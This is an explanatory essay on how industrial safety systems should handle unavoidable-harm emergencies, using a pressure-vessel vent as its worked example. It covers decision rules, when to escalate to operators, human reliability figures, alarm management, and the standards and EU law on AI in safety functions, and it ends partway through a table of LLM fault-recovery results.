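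The first sum might not justify spending much on pipe. However, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* bars companies from using such a calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. If plants of this kind normally pipe their gas to a safe place, this one must as well, unless it has an alternative that is at least as effective.

The monetary value of a life can settle whether to buy the pipe, but it doesn't help decide whether to open the vent, because multiplying both 0.6 and 1.0 by £2,264,000 doesn't change which is larger.

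### Consequence matrices

Many companies use a matrix that sorts accidents by severity and frequency and gives each combination a rating, instead of calculating expected deaths. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) reproduces one from IEC 61508, in which the loss of a single life is "critical" and the loss of several is "catastrophic".

If the vent always stayed shut, the burst would happen about once in 10,000 years, which is unacceptable on the matrix. If it always opened, one worker would die about once in 24,000 years and both would die about once in 110,000 years. Both of these risks are undesirable on the matrix, so opening the vent is better by this measure. But the matrix's "catastrophic" category covers both two deaths and 100, so a vessel that could kill only two people would get the same rating as this one.

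Some matrices also compare deaths with money. The process safety newsletter essay *AI and Process Safety Ethics* describes one that places a fatality on the same row as an economic loss of $10 million or more, and concludes that the matrix values a life at $10 million. That figure is too precise, because the row has no upper limit and would also include a loss of $500 million. The essay argues more convincingly that a hazard-review team can quietly overrule a matrix that gives a repugnant answer, but software that takes over the decision needs explicit weights for safety and production, which somebody has to choose.

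### Moving risk from one group to another

Opening the vent transfers risk. Under HSE guidance, if the transferred risk comes from the same hazard, the company subtracts it from the measure's benefit. One of HSE's examples is a fan that removes fumes from a workplace and blows them towards the public. If the transferred risk comes from a different hazard, the company must reduce it separately, and must drop the measure if that risk, properly controlled, is still greater than the risk the measure prevents.

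The vent passes either test, because 0.6 is less than 1.0. If the workers' danger counts as a separate hazard, the company must also do whatever is reasonably practicable to protect them, such as keeping people away from the outlet. But neither test includes the consent of the people who take on the risk.

Menon and Alexander ask for more. They argue that a company must explicitly justify any transfer, even one that reduces the total. Their example is a self-driving car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid one. They describe four *risk profiles*, which are ways of balancing a system's various risks while keeping the total as low as reasonably practicable:

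- *Fairness in improvement* aims to reduce every risk by a similar amount. The plant would spend something on the outlet and something on strengthening the vessel.
- *Fairness in outcome* aims to bring all risks to a similar level, starting with the worst. The plant would spend its money on the outlet until the workers' 30% came down towards everyone else's 1%.
- *Long-term risk benefit* accepts more danger now for less later, such as a year of extra needless releases while engineers tune a new controller.
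- *External risk transfer* raises the risk in one system to lower it in a wider one. If several vessels share a flare, one might delay its release so that the flare isn't overloaded.

Menon and Alexander expect designers to combine these profiles, and would use long-term benefit only to adjust the others. Fairness in outcome suits the venting case best, because cutting both risks by half a percentage point would halve the risk to the 100 people but leave the workers' risk at 29.5%. However, the profiles guide spending on a plant, and don't determine what the valve should do if the money has run out and the workers are still in danger.

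### Germany's code for self-driving cars

The nearest official attempt at a complete answer concerns roads. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, among them judges, engineers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules, several of which deal with unavoidable harm:

- Designers should prevent such dilemmas from arising in the first place.
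- Human life takes priority over animals and property.
- A system must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Those who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it.

The Commission also concluded that nobody can program a choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later find the driver not culpable. The Commission saw no way to turn such a judgement, made afterwards about one event, into a general instruction written beforehand.

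Its position on numbers is harder to interpret. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The two statements are compatible if the ban applies only when someone knows who the victims will be. On that reading, a vent that always opens at 12 bar could be acceptable, but a system that used cameras to count the people on each side and vented toward the smaller group would not be. This is awkward because a system that could see the outlet was empty would have good reason to use that information.

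Most of the code also makes sense for an industrial site, including its rules on saving lives before equipment, designing systems to avoid dilemmas, and ignoring age and sex. Its protection of uninvolved people clearly covers neighbours and probably covers a visitor at the outlet, but it is less clear whether it covers a contractor who came to repair something else.

The Commission's main reason for not programming dilemmas applies less well to industrial sites. It worried that each case depends on the specific situation and on people's unpredictable behaviour. A fenced site has fewer unknowns, since the company controls who enters, can find out where they are, and may be choosing between only two valve positions. The company can also ask its workers about the rule beforehand, which a carmaker can't do with every pedestrian. It can't avoid programming a choice, because the valve has to be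 in some position when the pressure passes its limit, even if the designers let a spring set that position.

### Where do the rules agree?

The rules give different answers in the venting case partly because its numbers are close. If the chance of a burst were 50%, keeping the vent shut would mean 50 expected deaths, and every rule in the table would favor opening it. Only someone who refused to redirect harm, however many deaths it prevented, would still object. A designer can therefore automate the extreme cases with some confidence and focus on the narrow range where the choice of rule changes the answer.

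The rules also agree when the safety action becomes less dangerous. Suppose the company had built a shelter beside the outlet that the workers could reach within seconds of an alarm, which cut their risk from 30% to 0.5% each. Opening the vent would then lead to 0.01 expected deaths, against 1.0 if it stayed closed. The worst-off person would be better off with the vent open, and opening it would save 100 times as many lives as it took. Even if the two people were visitors whose deaths counted ten times as much, opening the vent would still be better, at 0.1 against 1.0.

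A poorer shelter that cut each worker's risk only to 3% would reduce the expected deaths to 0.06, but under a rule that protects the worst-off person, the vent would still stay shut. The engineers therefore aim to get each worker's risk below 1%, the risk everyone else would face with the vent shut.

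## Should the system act or call a person?

Whatever rule a company adopts for dividing harm, a person or the automated system has to apply it before time runs out. *Escalation* means the system passes the decision to a person. Waiting for that person's answer exposes people to harm, so escalation is not always the cautious choice. Whether to escalate depends on how much time the person would have, how often people get such decisions right in that time, and how much harm the wait causes.

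### How much time does a person have?

The time available to a person is what remains of the process safety time after the equipment has taken its share:

available human time = process safety time − detection time − actuation time

In the venting case, that leaves a supervisor 50 of the 120 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it, find out who is near the vent, decide, and press a button.

Engineers estimate the chance of success with *human reliability analysis*, which assigns probabilities to human errors. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for the US nuclear regulator. For a control-room crew diagnosing a single abnormal event after a clear signal, THERP's standard figures are:

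| Time since the signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

By these figures, calling a supervisor in the venting case is the same as choosing to leave the vent shut. Nuclear regulators in several countries apply a similar 30-minute rule, under which a plant's safety analysis cannot count on operators to act in the first half hour of an accident. Any protection needed before then has to be automatic.

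THERP's figures rest largely on expert judgement, and the handbook allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction at 10, 20 and 30 minutes. They also combine two ways of failing. A newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, separates the chance of acting too late from the chance of acting wrongly. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding human errors in nuclear control rooms, follows that method in treating the time operators need as lognormal, which means that most responses cluster around a typical time but a few take far longer. If m is the median time, σ the spread and t the time available, then

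chance of being too late = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the median is 4 minutes and σ is 0.6, so that one response in 20 takes longer than about 11 minutes. The chance of being too late is then 99% at 1 minute, 6% at 10 minutes and 0.04% at 30 minutes, which is close to THERP's curve. However, extra time only removes lateness. If 2% of the operators who answer in time choose wrongly, the total chance of failure never falls below 2%, however long they have.

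### Comparing the machine with the person

Let q be the chance that the machine picks the wrong option and h the chance that the person picks the wrong one or answers too late. Let L be the number of extra deaths to expect from a wrong choice, and w the deaths to expect from each minute of waiting. If a person has t minutes, the machine should act at once when

q × L < h × L + w × t

Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong choice kills two people on average, and each minute of waiting adds 0.002 expected deaths because an overheated vessel slowly weakens. These numbers are invented, but h comes from THERP. For simplicity, assume the person uses all the time available.

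| Time available | Machine acts at once | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.10 | 2.0 + 0.002 = 2.002 |
| 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22 |
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 0.002 + 0.06 = 0.062 |

The machine should act if there are 1 or 10 minutes to respond, and the person should decide if there are 30. The 1-minute result is robust, but the 10-minute result depends on how reliable the crew is. If the crew were ten times as reliable as THERP's central figure, the person's total would fall from 0.22 to 0.04.

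More time isn't always better, either. At 20 minutes the person's total is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, slightly lower than at 30, because the last ten minutes of waiting add more to the total than they remove by reducing errors. A company with these numbers should ask for an answer within 20 minutes even if the vessel would last for 30.

The 30-minute result depends on which reliability figure the company believes. To beat the machine, the person has to fail less than once in 50 times. THERP's 0.001 is well below that. But HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites, typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly on 1 demand in 10, even in a well-designed system. That would raise the person's total to 0.26, so the machine should act. HSE allows 1 in 100 where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. That would lower the total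 to 0.08, so the person should decide.

HSE's figures are safer to use in a chemical plant because THERP describes a nuclear crew. Other industries have mostly had to borrow from nuclear methods. For example, Hogenboom, Laumann and Gould used a nuclear method to estimate how often offshore operators would fail to manually start a *blowdown*, the emergency release of a platform's gas. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) identified a lack of quantitative work on human error outside the nuclear industry and found no joint analysis of human error and AI failure. The lack of joint analysis matters here because the rule treats q and h as separate numbers. If a faulty sensor misleads both the software and the operator, consulting the operator delays the response without providing an independent check.

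### How reliable are operators?

Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, teaches analysts that people performing normally make an error in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 attempts. Under poor conditions, the rate ranges from 1 in 10 attempts to every attempt. An unavoidable-harm emergency involves most of those poor conditions, including stress, conflicting information and an unfamiliar problem.

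Safety calculations nevertheless often rely on an operator. In *layer-of-protection analysis*, engineers list the independent protections against an accident and multiply their failure probabilities. An operator who responds to an alarm usually counts as one layer that cuts the risk by a factor of ten. In the venting case, the company needed to cut the risk by a factor of 200. If it credited an operator with a factor of ten, the vent would have to provide only a factor of 20, which would lower its requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1. But an operator with 50 seconds to respond would almost never succeed, so the vessel would burst about once in 2,000 years instead of once in 20,000.

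Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims credit for an operator's response to an alarm has to assess the whole chain, from the sensor and the alarm to the operator and the valve the operator moves. If the company claims that this chain reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, it must treat the whole chain as a safety instrumented system with its own safety integrity level (SIL). Alarm levels must also leave the operator enough time to respond, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*.

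EEMUA, an association of engineering companies whose guide to alarm systems HSE cites, sets further conditions. A safety alarm should be independent of the control system, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active. The operator needs training and a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". This last condition rules out most unavoidable-harm emergencies, where the right response depends on who is standing where. Fixed logic could also carry out a simple, invariant response faster than an operator. The factor of ten credited to operators therefore applies mainly to work that needs no judgement, and it is little evidence of how well they would choose between two groups of people.

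### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Lightning had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. Liquid then built up because a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators less effective, that the screens gave them no overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Shutting down was a safe option, so this was not an unavoidable-harm emergency. But the accident shows a problem with deciding whether to call a person based only on how much time is available. THERP would give a crew with five hours a negligible chance of failure,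 yet this crew had that long and failed because its information was bad. The false valve reading would probably have misled software too, although software could have compared it with the flow through the pipe.

EEMUA recommends less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven the rate was about 25 times the post-upset limit. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, a rate that an operator can't manage effectively. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The Kuraray operators were receiving about 160 alarms an hour, or nearly 27 every ten minutes.

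The control-system maker Honeywell (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles and found that about a third met the target for normal operation. Another quarter had a "manageable" one or two alarms per ten minutes, and around four in ten had more. Honeywell found the target for upsets harder to meet. The survey is old, and the guide has since reached a fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), but the problem has persisted. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, analysed 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and found too many alarms during upsets and an overwhelming number with little operational value.

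A system that calls a person during an alarm flood adds another alarm, so it has to silence or group the others before it escalates. Alarm floods are most likely in the emergencies where the call matters most, so a designer should estimate h from drills that include a realistic flood rather than from simulator sessions with few alarms.

### Does automation make people worse at taking over?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hardest parts and takes away the practice needed to do them. An operator whose system handles every ordinary upset will face a difficult one perhaps once in a career.

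Some of the best evidence comes from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, and operating a refinery differs from flying. Still, when a system calls an operator, the operator has to work out what is happening while the equipment moves the valves, and this relies on the kind of skill that had faded most in the pilots.

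Drills can restore some of this skill, but they take time and money. A company that wants to claim credit for its operators as a safeguard has to keep paying for drills even after automation has made the operators look unnecessary.

### What can a person add?

Calling a person can be justified even if people make no fewer errors than the system. A supervisor may know something that no sensor records, such as that they sent an electrician behind the vent ten minutes ago. Staff can find options that nobody programmed, such as shouting to the workers or having a crew leave its train. Some people also think that only a person should accept harm to others, because a person can understand what is at stake and answer for the decision afterwards.

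The argument from missing information is strongest when the designers know their model is incomplete, and weaker when the company could have entered the missing fact beforehand. For example, if workers log in at a gate near the vent, the safety system can use their positions within a second, so the supervisor's memory adds less.

The argument from authority has a similar weakness. A company's senior managers can consult the workers and accept responsibility for a rule in advance, and the machine can then carry it out. The person on shift may have less authority than the managers who approved the rule. At the Sunshine Mine, for example, the supervisors on duty were reluctant to order the fans off.

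It is also dangerous to give somebody the final decision but no real chance to make it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the company and the designers, although the design had already determined the outcome. An operator with 50 seconds and one "approve" button is in this position. Laws that require human oversight don't change that if the operator has no time to exercise it. Even with several minutes to act, the dispatchers at Commerce didn't know how fast the cars were moving.

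A company can test whether its operator has control by running drills in which the machine's choice is sometimes wrong. If the machine is wrong in 10 of 100 drills and the operator corrects 8 of those errors, the operator's review is useful. If the operator approves all 100 choices, the review is a formality that catches no errors.

Real control also needs preparation. HSE (2001) provides a method for assessing whether a control room has enough staff. Among other things, it requires that operators can gather information and intervene when needed, that phone calls and nuisance alarms don't distract them, that anyone who has to help can arrive in time, and that there is backup communication that the same event can't disable. Anyone planning for emergencies at a plant that fails these conditions should assume that calls for help will go unanswered.

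### Designs between acting alone and asking first

A system can combine a machine's speed with a person's knowledge. The four designs below differ mainly in what happens if the person doesn't respond.

Under an **act, then notify** approach, the system opens the vent when the pressure passes its limit, then tells the operators what it did, who may be hurt and what they can still change. They can send help, keep others away from the gas, or close the vent once the pressure has fallen. This approach suits emergencies that leave a person a minute or less to respond. Notifying operators afterwards can't correct a wrong action, but it stops staff from making things worse through not knowing what happened. HSE already expects protection systems to indicate that they were triggered and that they completed the action.

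The system can propose an action, wait for an operator, and take a default action if no one answers in time. It displays its preferred option, lists the people each option endangers, and starts a countdown. The operator can approve the proposal or choose something else. If the countdown ends without an answer, the system checks its sensors again and takes the default action, which in this design is its preferred option.

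The default makes a large difference in the worked example. With one minute available, asking a person and doing nothing without an answer led to 2.002 expected deaths. With the default, the operator's silence leads to the machine's own choice a minute late, for 0.102 expected deaths against 0.10 if it had acted at once. With ten minutes, the result depends on how people fail:

- If every failure is a silence, the total is (0.1 × 0.05 × 2) + 0.02 = 0.03, much better than the machine alone.
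- If half the failures are wrong answers, the total is (0.05 × 2) + (0.05 × 0.05 × 2) + 0.02 = 0.125, slightly worse than the machine alone.

A timeout protects people when the operator doesn't answer, but not when the operator answers wrongly. Wrong answers become more likely if the countdown pushes the operator to guess. An "I don't know" button that returns the decision to the system would help, as long as nobody punishes operators for using it.

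Under **delay with veto**, the system announces that it will act in, say, 30 seconds unless someone stops it. The operator only has to spot a reason not to go ahead, such as a colleague beside the outlet, rather than compare all the options. EU rules on passenger alarms similarly give a train driver about ten seconds to stop the brakes from applying.

A veto can also block the right action. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the operator vetoes 80% of its wrong actions, and blocking a right action does as much harm as allowing a wrong one. The veto then prevents 4 errors in every 100 emergencies. The machine is right in 95 of those emergencies, so the veto does more harm than good if the operator blocks more than about 4% of its correct actions. This threshold falls as the machine improves. At an error rate of 1%, the veto helps only if the operator blocks fewer than 1 in 100 correct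 actions.

In a **reversible-action-first** design, the system starts with a step that it can undo and that hurts nobody, and uses the time gained to ask the operator. In the venting case, it might partly close the inlet to slow the rise in pressure. If that gave the operator ten minutes instead of 50 seconds, operator failure would go from almost certain to about a 1 in 10 chance, by THERP's figures. This is usually the best design where the equipment allows it. The designer has to check that the first step doesn't close off a later option, because slowing the flow through one vessel may raise the pressure in another.

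A well-designed plant could use all four. As soon as the pressure began to climb abnormally, the system would partly close the inlet and show the operators a proposal with a countdown. If the pressure kept rising faster than expected, the system would shorten the countdown to a brief veto period. If less than a minute remained, it would open the vent and notify everyone.

### Warning, advice and intervention in mines

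Mines already grade their collision-avoidance equipment by how much it leaves to the driver. EMESRT, a group of mining companies that works on equipment safety, numbers its layers of protection against vehicle collisions from 1 to 9, and the last three are electronic. At level 7, the system alerts the driver to a nearby vehicle or person. At level 8, it advises the driver what to do, such as slow down. At level 9, the system itself slows or stops the machine.

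The levels differ in the time they need. Suppose a truck is moving at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Once the brakes are on, it needs 31 metres to stop. The response times in the table are invented, but their order is realistic because a driver who receives advice doesn't have to work out what a warning means.

| Level | Time before braking starts | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person 30 metres ahead |
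|---|---|---|---|
| 7, warning | 2.5 seconds | 59 metres | 39 km/h |
| 8, advice | 2.0 seconds | 53 metres | 35 km/h |
| 9, intervention | 0.5 seconds | 36 metres | 18 km/h |

If the system detects someone 80 metres away, a warning is enough, and the driver may know that the person is a spotter standing safely behind a barrier. At 45 metres, only intervention can stop the truck in time. At 30 metres, the truck hits the person in all three cases if it keeps to its path, but intervention more than halves the speed at impact. A sensible system therefore uses the levels in sequence as the truck gets closer and the driver has less time to react.

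Intervening can still be wrong if a second truck is following closely or the road is wet enough for hard braking to cause a slide. A system that brakes by itself needs information about what is behind the truck as well as in front of it.

A collision at an open-pit mine in Western Australia involved several of these levels. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes how, during a night shift, a control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The truck turned across the path of an oncoming water cart, whose driver tried to swerve, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

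The water cart had a display, roughly a level 7 control, that let its driver monitor the truck's path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the water cart, but WorkSafe Western Australia found that the truck's speed of about 40 km/h and its response time meant it couldn't prevent the collision.

Asking the control room operator at that point would have been useless, because only seconds remained. Human judgement would have been useful earlier, when someone released the new turning loop in the control system. The regulator lists inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads as a contributing cause. Requiring someone to mark a road on the ground before it opened in the software would have given people hours to decide. The software could also have shown the operator the water cart's position and delayed the turn until the cart had passed.

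### When should a system refuse an order?

The truck at that mine was following a person's instruction. Designers have to decide beforehand whether a system should comply when it detects that an instruction would endanger people.

Simple equipment has blocked operators' commands for decades. An interlock, for example, can stop an operator from opening a reactor that is still under pressure. Blocking the command is easy to justify in that case because keeping the reactor shut hurts nobody.

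Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose a wider scheme. Before carrying out a command, a machine would check whether it is feasible, safe, consistent with laws and ethical norms, and efficient. If the machine refuses, it must give reasons that the user can examine. Whether the user may then override the refusal depends on who is at risk:

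- If the command endangers only the person giving it, that person may override.
- If it endangers others, such as nearby workers, the user may not, because those people can't consent to the risk in the same way.
- If it endangers only the machine, the user may override in an emergency.

To override the system, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. The distinction between risk to oneself and risk to others is useful because, as Slavkovik and colleagues point out, an operator might otherwise use an override to escape danger at other workers' expense.

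Applied literally, however, the scheme fails in an unavoidable-harm emergency. The machine would refuse an order to open the vent because that endangers the two workers, and it would also refuse an order to keep the vent shut because that endangers the people around the vessel. Nobody could override either refusal, even though refusing also harms people. The paper does call for a flexible ranking of safety priorities, and in these emergencies the check has to compare the order with the alternatives instead of testing only whether the order is safe.

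Error rates help to decide who should prevail when the machine and the operator disagree. Suppose there are two options, the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the operator is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 14% of cases:

- Machine right, operator wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
- Machine wrong, operator right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

The machine is therefore right in about 68% of disagreements. If the operator were wrong only 1% of the time, the operator would be right in 84% of them. The 68% figure favours the machine when there is no time to talk, but it is weak grounds for locking out an operator who may have seen something the sensors missed. With a minute to spare, the system could show the operator the fact its choice depends on, such as "two people detected at the outlet", and ask the operator to confirm the order. An operator who had overlooked the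 two people could then change the order, while one who had just watched them leave could confirm it.

Another proposal would make the transfer of control gradual. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to work out when a car may justifiably take over from its driver. Respect for the driver's control can then count for less as sensor readings worsen, instead of dropping to zero at a single threshold. Narayanan objects to fixed ethical rules because they can leave a machine with no course of action when every option harms someone. But a valve controller using this method would still need a threshold to turn its graded score into "open" or "shut". Operators can plan more easily around a threshold they know in advance than around a blend of scores they can't work out during an emergency.

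A system should most strongly resist orders to switch off a protection, because their effect lasts after the person who gave them has left, as with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha. The system can display such an override, limit how long it lasts, and require a second person to approve it. The approver should be someone whose own job the order does not make easier.

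## What may machine learning and language models decide?

Comparing a machine's judgement with an operator's requires the machine's error rate, such as the hypothetical 5%. A trained model is harder for engineers to predict than fixed logic because its rule comes from data, and a language-model agent may do something no designer listed. Standards bodies, security agencies and EU lawmakers have begun to limit what such software may decide, mostly before anyone has measured how well it decides in an emergency.

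### A scheme for classifying AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risks and methods but doesn't prescribe a single approach. According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

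TR 5469 grades AI by *usage level*, which describes where the AI is used, and by *technology class*, which describes whether engineers have methods to show that it is safe enough. The right-hand column below applies the usage levels to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically | A model estimates the chance of a burst and opens the vent |
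| A2 | In the safety system, without making such decisions | A model checks whether dirt has plugged a sensor's tube |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI writes the code that opens the vent |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions | AI suggests hazards for the review team to consider |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI controller keeps the pressure steady |
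| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | An assistant drafts shift reports from copied data |

There are three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would achieve it.

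Under TR 5469, existing standards are sufficient for Class I at every usage level, and for any class at level D. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III at these levels. It also says AI at these levels should stop learning before it goes into service, because a model that keeps learning drifts from the behaviour engineers tested.

The class depends on the problem as well as the software. If a model forecasts the vessel's pressure from a well-understood relationship between flow and temperature, engineers can check it against the physics, but they have no comparable theory for a neural network that detects people in camera images. Parts of a single component can also belong to different classes. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition's example, a neural network's underlying code libraries are Class I, while the deep learning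 model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

Level C is easy to underrate. The company designed the vessel's protection to allow one burst in 20,000 years. If an AI controller doubled how often the pressure exceeded its limit, the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years. The workers at the outlet would also face twice as many genuine releases, even though nobody had changed the vent.

TR 5469 warns that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. This is a serious problem for unavoidable-harm emergencies, because a plant where a blocked outlet is expected once a century will have almost no data from one. A language-model agent that decided whether to open the vent would be at level A1. It would probably be in Class III, because there is no accepted way to show how often it would choose wrongly.

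### How will the new standards use the classes?

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes, but the drafts circulated in 2025 differ on which ones it covers. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software if developers also meet the requirements of a companion series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't include Class III. However, a note allows hardware to have a safety integrity level (SIL) whatever class of software it runs, so a supplier could truthfully advertise SIL 2 hardware running a model that the standard doesn't cover.

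The draft of Part 3, on software, lists all three classes after the words "does apply" and leaves out the condition about TS 22440. Taken literally, this wording would extend the standard to software that is beyond any known method, according to TR 5469. This is probably an editing mistake, since two words in the clause run together and the two drafts give different numbers for the same definitions. A third draft, of Part 4, adds IEC's definitions of the classes.

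TS 22440 comes from a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 contains requirements and Part 3 worked examples. According to its project listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned German edition of Part 1, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design or verify safety functions.

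As of December 2026, neither the third edition nor TS 22440 appears to be in force. IEC registered the final text of the third edition's software part on 1 June. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April, according to its latest listing. If the third edition arrives in early 2027, as the 61508 Association expects, it may come out before TS 22440. The standard would then cover Class II software only if developers meet requirements that are still in draft.

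### What do the security agencies advise?

In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK contributed. The guidance concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

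The agencies give two direct reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can *hallucinate*, meaning that it invents a plausible but false answer, which could mislead operators. They list other problems that would matter in an emergency:

- A model can become less accurate when the plant changes.
- Engineers may be unable to find out why it made a decision.
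- False alarms from AI can distract operators.
- It may respond too slowly for the process.

The warning doesn't cover all machine learning. The same guidance describes small, pre-trained models in local controllers that detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant.

For AI that acts on plant equipment, the agencies want a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures. They should also limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

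The choice of fallback matters in the venting case because, if the AI fails with 50 seconds left, a supervisor has too little time to take over, but fixed logic that opens the vent at 12 bar can do so immediately.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no error rates, so its conclusion is an expert judgement. It is still a sensible default because nobody has published measurements that would justify an exception.

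### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on *high-risk* systems, which include some safety components. One category covers critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants, railways and mines aren't on that list, but AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that already needs an independent assessment.

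Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. Companies that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an AI system that opened the vent automatically could comply. The duty to provide a safe halt is harder to meet, because neither position of the valve is safe for everyone. The designers have to choose in advance which position the valve takes when someone presses the stop button.

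These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for critical infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The same changes leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour". It is arguable whether this phrase covers a model that stops learning before sale, which is the only kind TR 5469 envisages in a safety function. Machines with self-evolving control systems must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. For autonomous mobile machines, such as mine trucks, a supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe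 position, but this would not help if the machine had lost its network connection.

### Who answers when an authorised system harms someone?

The manufacturer, not the assessor or the machine, remains responsible after approval. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the product meets the rules and takes responsibility for it, even when an independent body has assessed the product.

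The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate AI liability proposal that would have made negligence claims easier, so national law still governs those claims.

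These rules suit malfunctions, such as a model that fails to detect a worker, but they fit poorly when an AI system does what its owner specified. If the vent opens at 12 bar and burns two workers, it may still not be defective. A court would then ask whether the company should have put the outlet there and whether it did enough to keep people away. In Britain, that means asking whether further precautions were reasonably practicable.

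The company that chose the rule should therefore expect to answer for it. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly conclude that "humans are responsible for functional safety."

### Can language models recover a faulty plant?

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, ran two experiments at Imperial College London. The first treated fault recovery as finding a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a random network of 4 to 25 plant states. One agent proposed a route, another checked each step against the permitted transitions, and a third reported any error so that the first could try again, up to five times.

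| Model | First route valid | Valid route after retries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% | 2.7–4.3 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini | 70–100% | 100% | 1.7–3.1 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 (small, run locally) | 25–95% | 30–95% | 4–37 seconds |

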